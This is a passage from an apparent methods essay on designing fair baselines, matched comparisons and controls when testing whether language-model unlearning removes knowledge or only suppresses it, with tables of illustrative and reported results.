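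A researcher who can run only one baseline should choose it based on the claim they want to test. Plain IDK training is the cleaner check on whether a test can distinguish refusal from forgetting. DPO is the stronger baseline, so a researcher who claims that a new method works better than refusal training should compare it with DPO.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* has a good example of a control that changes only one thing. The full method uses a filter to recognise forget questions and then rotates the model's activations. The control keeps the filter but replaces the rotation with an instruction to refuse. On TOFU's 1% forget set, the control got a forgetting score of 0.13 and the full method got 0.68, with the same model utility, so the rotation was responsible for most of the forgetting score. But the score depends on the probability the model gives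 the true answer, which an instruction barely changes. This made the control easy to beat, and a DPO model would have been a harder test.

### Matching data, compute and tuning

The baseline and the unlearning method should start from the same model and use the same documents, because the choice of documents can matter more than the method. RMU usually brings the biology score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct close to chance, but in *From Domains to Instances* it lowered that score by only 1%, to 70.4%, when its forget texts came from a keyword-based generator.

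Equal compute is harder to define, because one method may train on whole papers and another on short questions. Matching the number of examples isn't enough, because learning rates can also differ. In Łucki and colleagues' biology experiments, the rates for NPO and DPO differed tenfold. Papers should report the number of tokens processed, the number of steps, the learning rate and which weights were trained.

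Tuning effort is easier to equalise. Each method should get the same number of trials, and the researcher should decide in advance how to choose the best trial, using questions that appear in neither the final test nor the recovery tests. A neglected baseline can perform so badly that almost any new method would beat it. In *OFMU*, Asif and Amiri (2025) report that DPO with refusals reduced the utility of Llama-2-7B from 0.64 to 0.04 on TOFU's 10% forget set, averaged over five runs. Mekala and colleagues got 0.59 with the same kind of training after searching for good settings.

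### Matching general ability

The most important thing to match is how much general ability each model has left. These numbers are invented:

| | MMLU | WMDP after training | WMDP after recovery test | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 65 | | |
| Refusal baseline | 58 | 35 | 59 | 80% |
| Unlearning method | 48 | 28 | 47 | 51% |
| Refusal baseline, trained harder | 48 | 28 | 46 | 49% |

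Unlearning's apparent advantage in the first comparison comes from the greater damage it does to the model. The unlearned model recovers only 51% of its lost accuracy, compared with 80% for the refusal baseline, but it also loses 12 points on MMLU, while the baseline loses two. When the researcher trains the baseline harder, until it has also lost 12 points, its recovery falls to 49%.

If the harder-trained baseline had returned to 58, it would have recovered 81% of the gap, and general damage would be a poor explanation for the unlearning method's lead.

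Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose a cheap way to match models after training. They mix the weights of the original and unlearned models:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

They choose the largest α that keeps a set share of the original model's score on the retain set, then compare forgetting. They found that this was smoother and took less compute than matching models by changing their training settings. The table shows extraction strength on the forgotten TOFU authors for Llama-2-7B after matching, where lower means more forgetting.

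| | 1% forget set | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Plain IDK training | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

RMU has no consistent advantage over plain IDK training here. It does worse at 1%, better at 5% and about the same at 10%. NPO ties with IDK training at 1% but forgets much more on the larger sets. Small differences in the table mean little because the matching was approximate, with the four methods' scores on the retained authors ranging from 0.71 to 0.79.

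Mixing in the original weights is less suitable before a recovery test because it may restore some of the hidden knowledge. A safer method is to save copies of each model during training and compare copies with similar general ability. The ranking may change with the level of ability, so researchers should compare models at more than one level, as *GRU* (2025) does with targets of 85, 90 and 95% of the original performance.

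Two models can meet the same minimum standard for general ability without being closely matched. *CALIBURN* counts general ability as satisfactory if it falls by no more than 15%, which for Zephyr-7B would allow an MMLU score as low as 49.4%. The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested (57.1%) and their DPO baseline (49.7%) would both pass, although they are more than seven points apart.

### Controls for recovery tests

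A recovery test needs at least these controls:

- Apply the same fine-tuning to the original model. If its score rises, the test taught the model something, and part of the other models' gain may have the same cause. If it falls, the fine-tuning did damage.
- When removing a direction from the activations, also remove random ones at the same layers. This is a weak control, because one random direction among the 4,096 dimensions of Zephyr-7B's activations accounts for very little of them. A direction computed in the same way from two harmless topics is a better one.
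- Measure general ability before and after the test. If MMLU rises along with WMDP, the test may have repaired the model rather than uncovered hidden knowledge.
- Train each model several times with different random seeds. In *TULIP*, LUNAR's forget quality on one TOFU task averaged 0.54 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A single run could have suggested a narrow pass or a near-perfect one.
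- Read a sample of the answers, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. Łucki and colleagues found adversarial prompts that got the RMU model to converse again, but its answers to WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident.

Where a model that never learned the material exists, it should go through the same tests.

The tests must also be equal. Every model should get the same recovery text in the same format, and the text shouldn't include examples from any model's earlier training. If a researcher tries 16 versions of a test on one model and reports the best, the baseline should get 16 versions too. The researcher should pick the best version on one set of questions and report its score on another.

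### From results to claims

Yoon and colleagues accept qualified names such as "behaviour unlearning", but only if the name limits what counts as evidence. The same rule works for results. Unless otherwise noted, each row of the table applies to models with similar general ability and to results that hold across seeds.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Open answers disappear, but forced-choice accuracy stays high | The model withholds answers |
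| Forced-choice accuracy falls to the level of the DPO baseline, with no recovery tests | The method lowers the test score as much as DPO does; removal is untested |
| The method matches the refusal baseline on every recovery test | No evidence of removal beyond what refusal training achieves |
| Less knowledge comes back than after plain IDK training, but as much as after DPO | The method is harder to undo than refusal alone, but no better than refusal with a penalty on the true answer |
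| Less comes back than after either baseline, but the unlearned model lost more general ability | None until the researcher repeats the comparison at equal ability |
| Less comes back than after either baseline in some tests, but not in others | The method resists those particular tests better |
| Less comes back than after either baseline in every test, but more than in a never-trained model | The method hides the knowledge better or removes part of it; some remains |
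| No more comes back than in a never-trained model, while the same tests restore the knowledge in both baselines | Good evidence of removal, within the reach of those tests |
| Little comes back in any model, including the refusal baselines | None about removal, because the tests may be too weak |
| More comes back than after either baseline | The method is easier to undo than refusal training |
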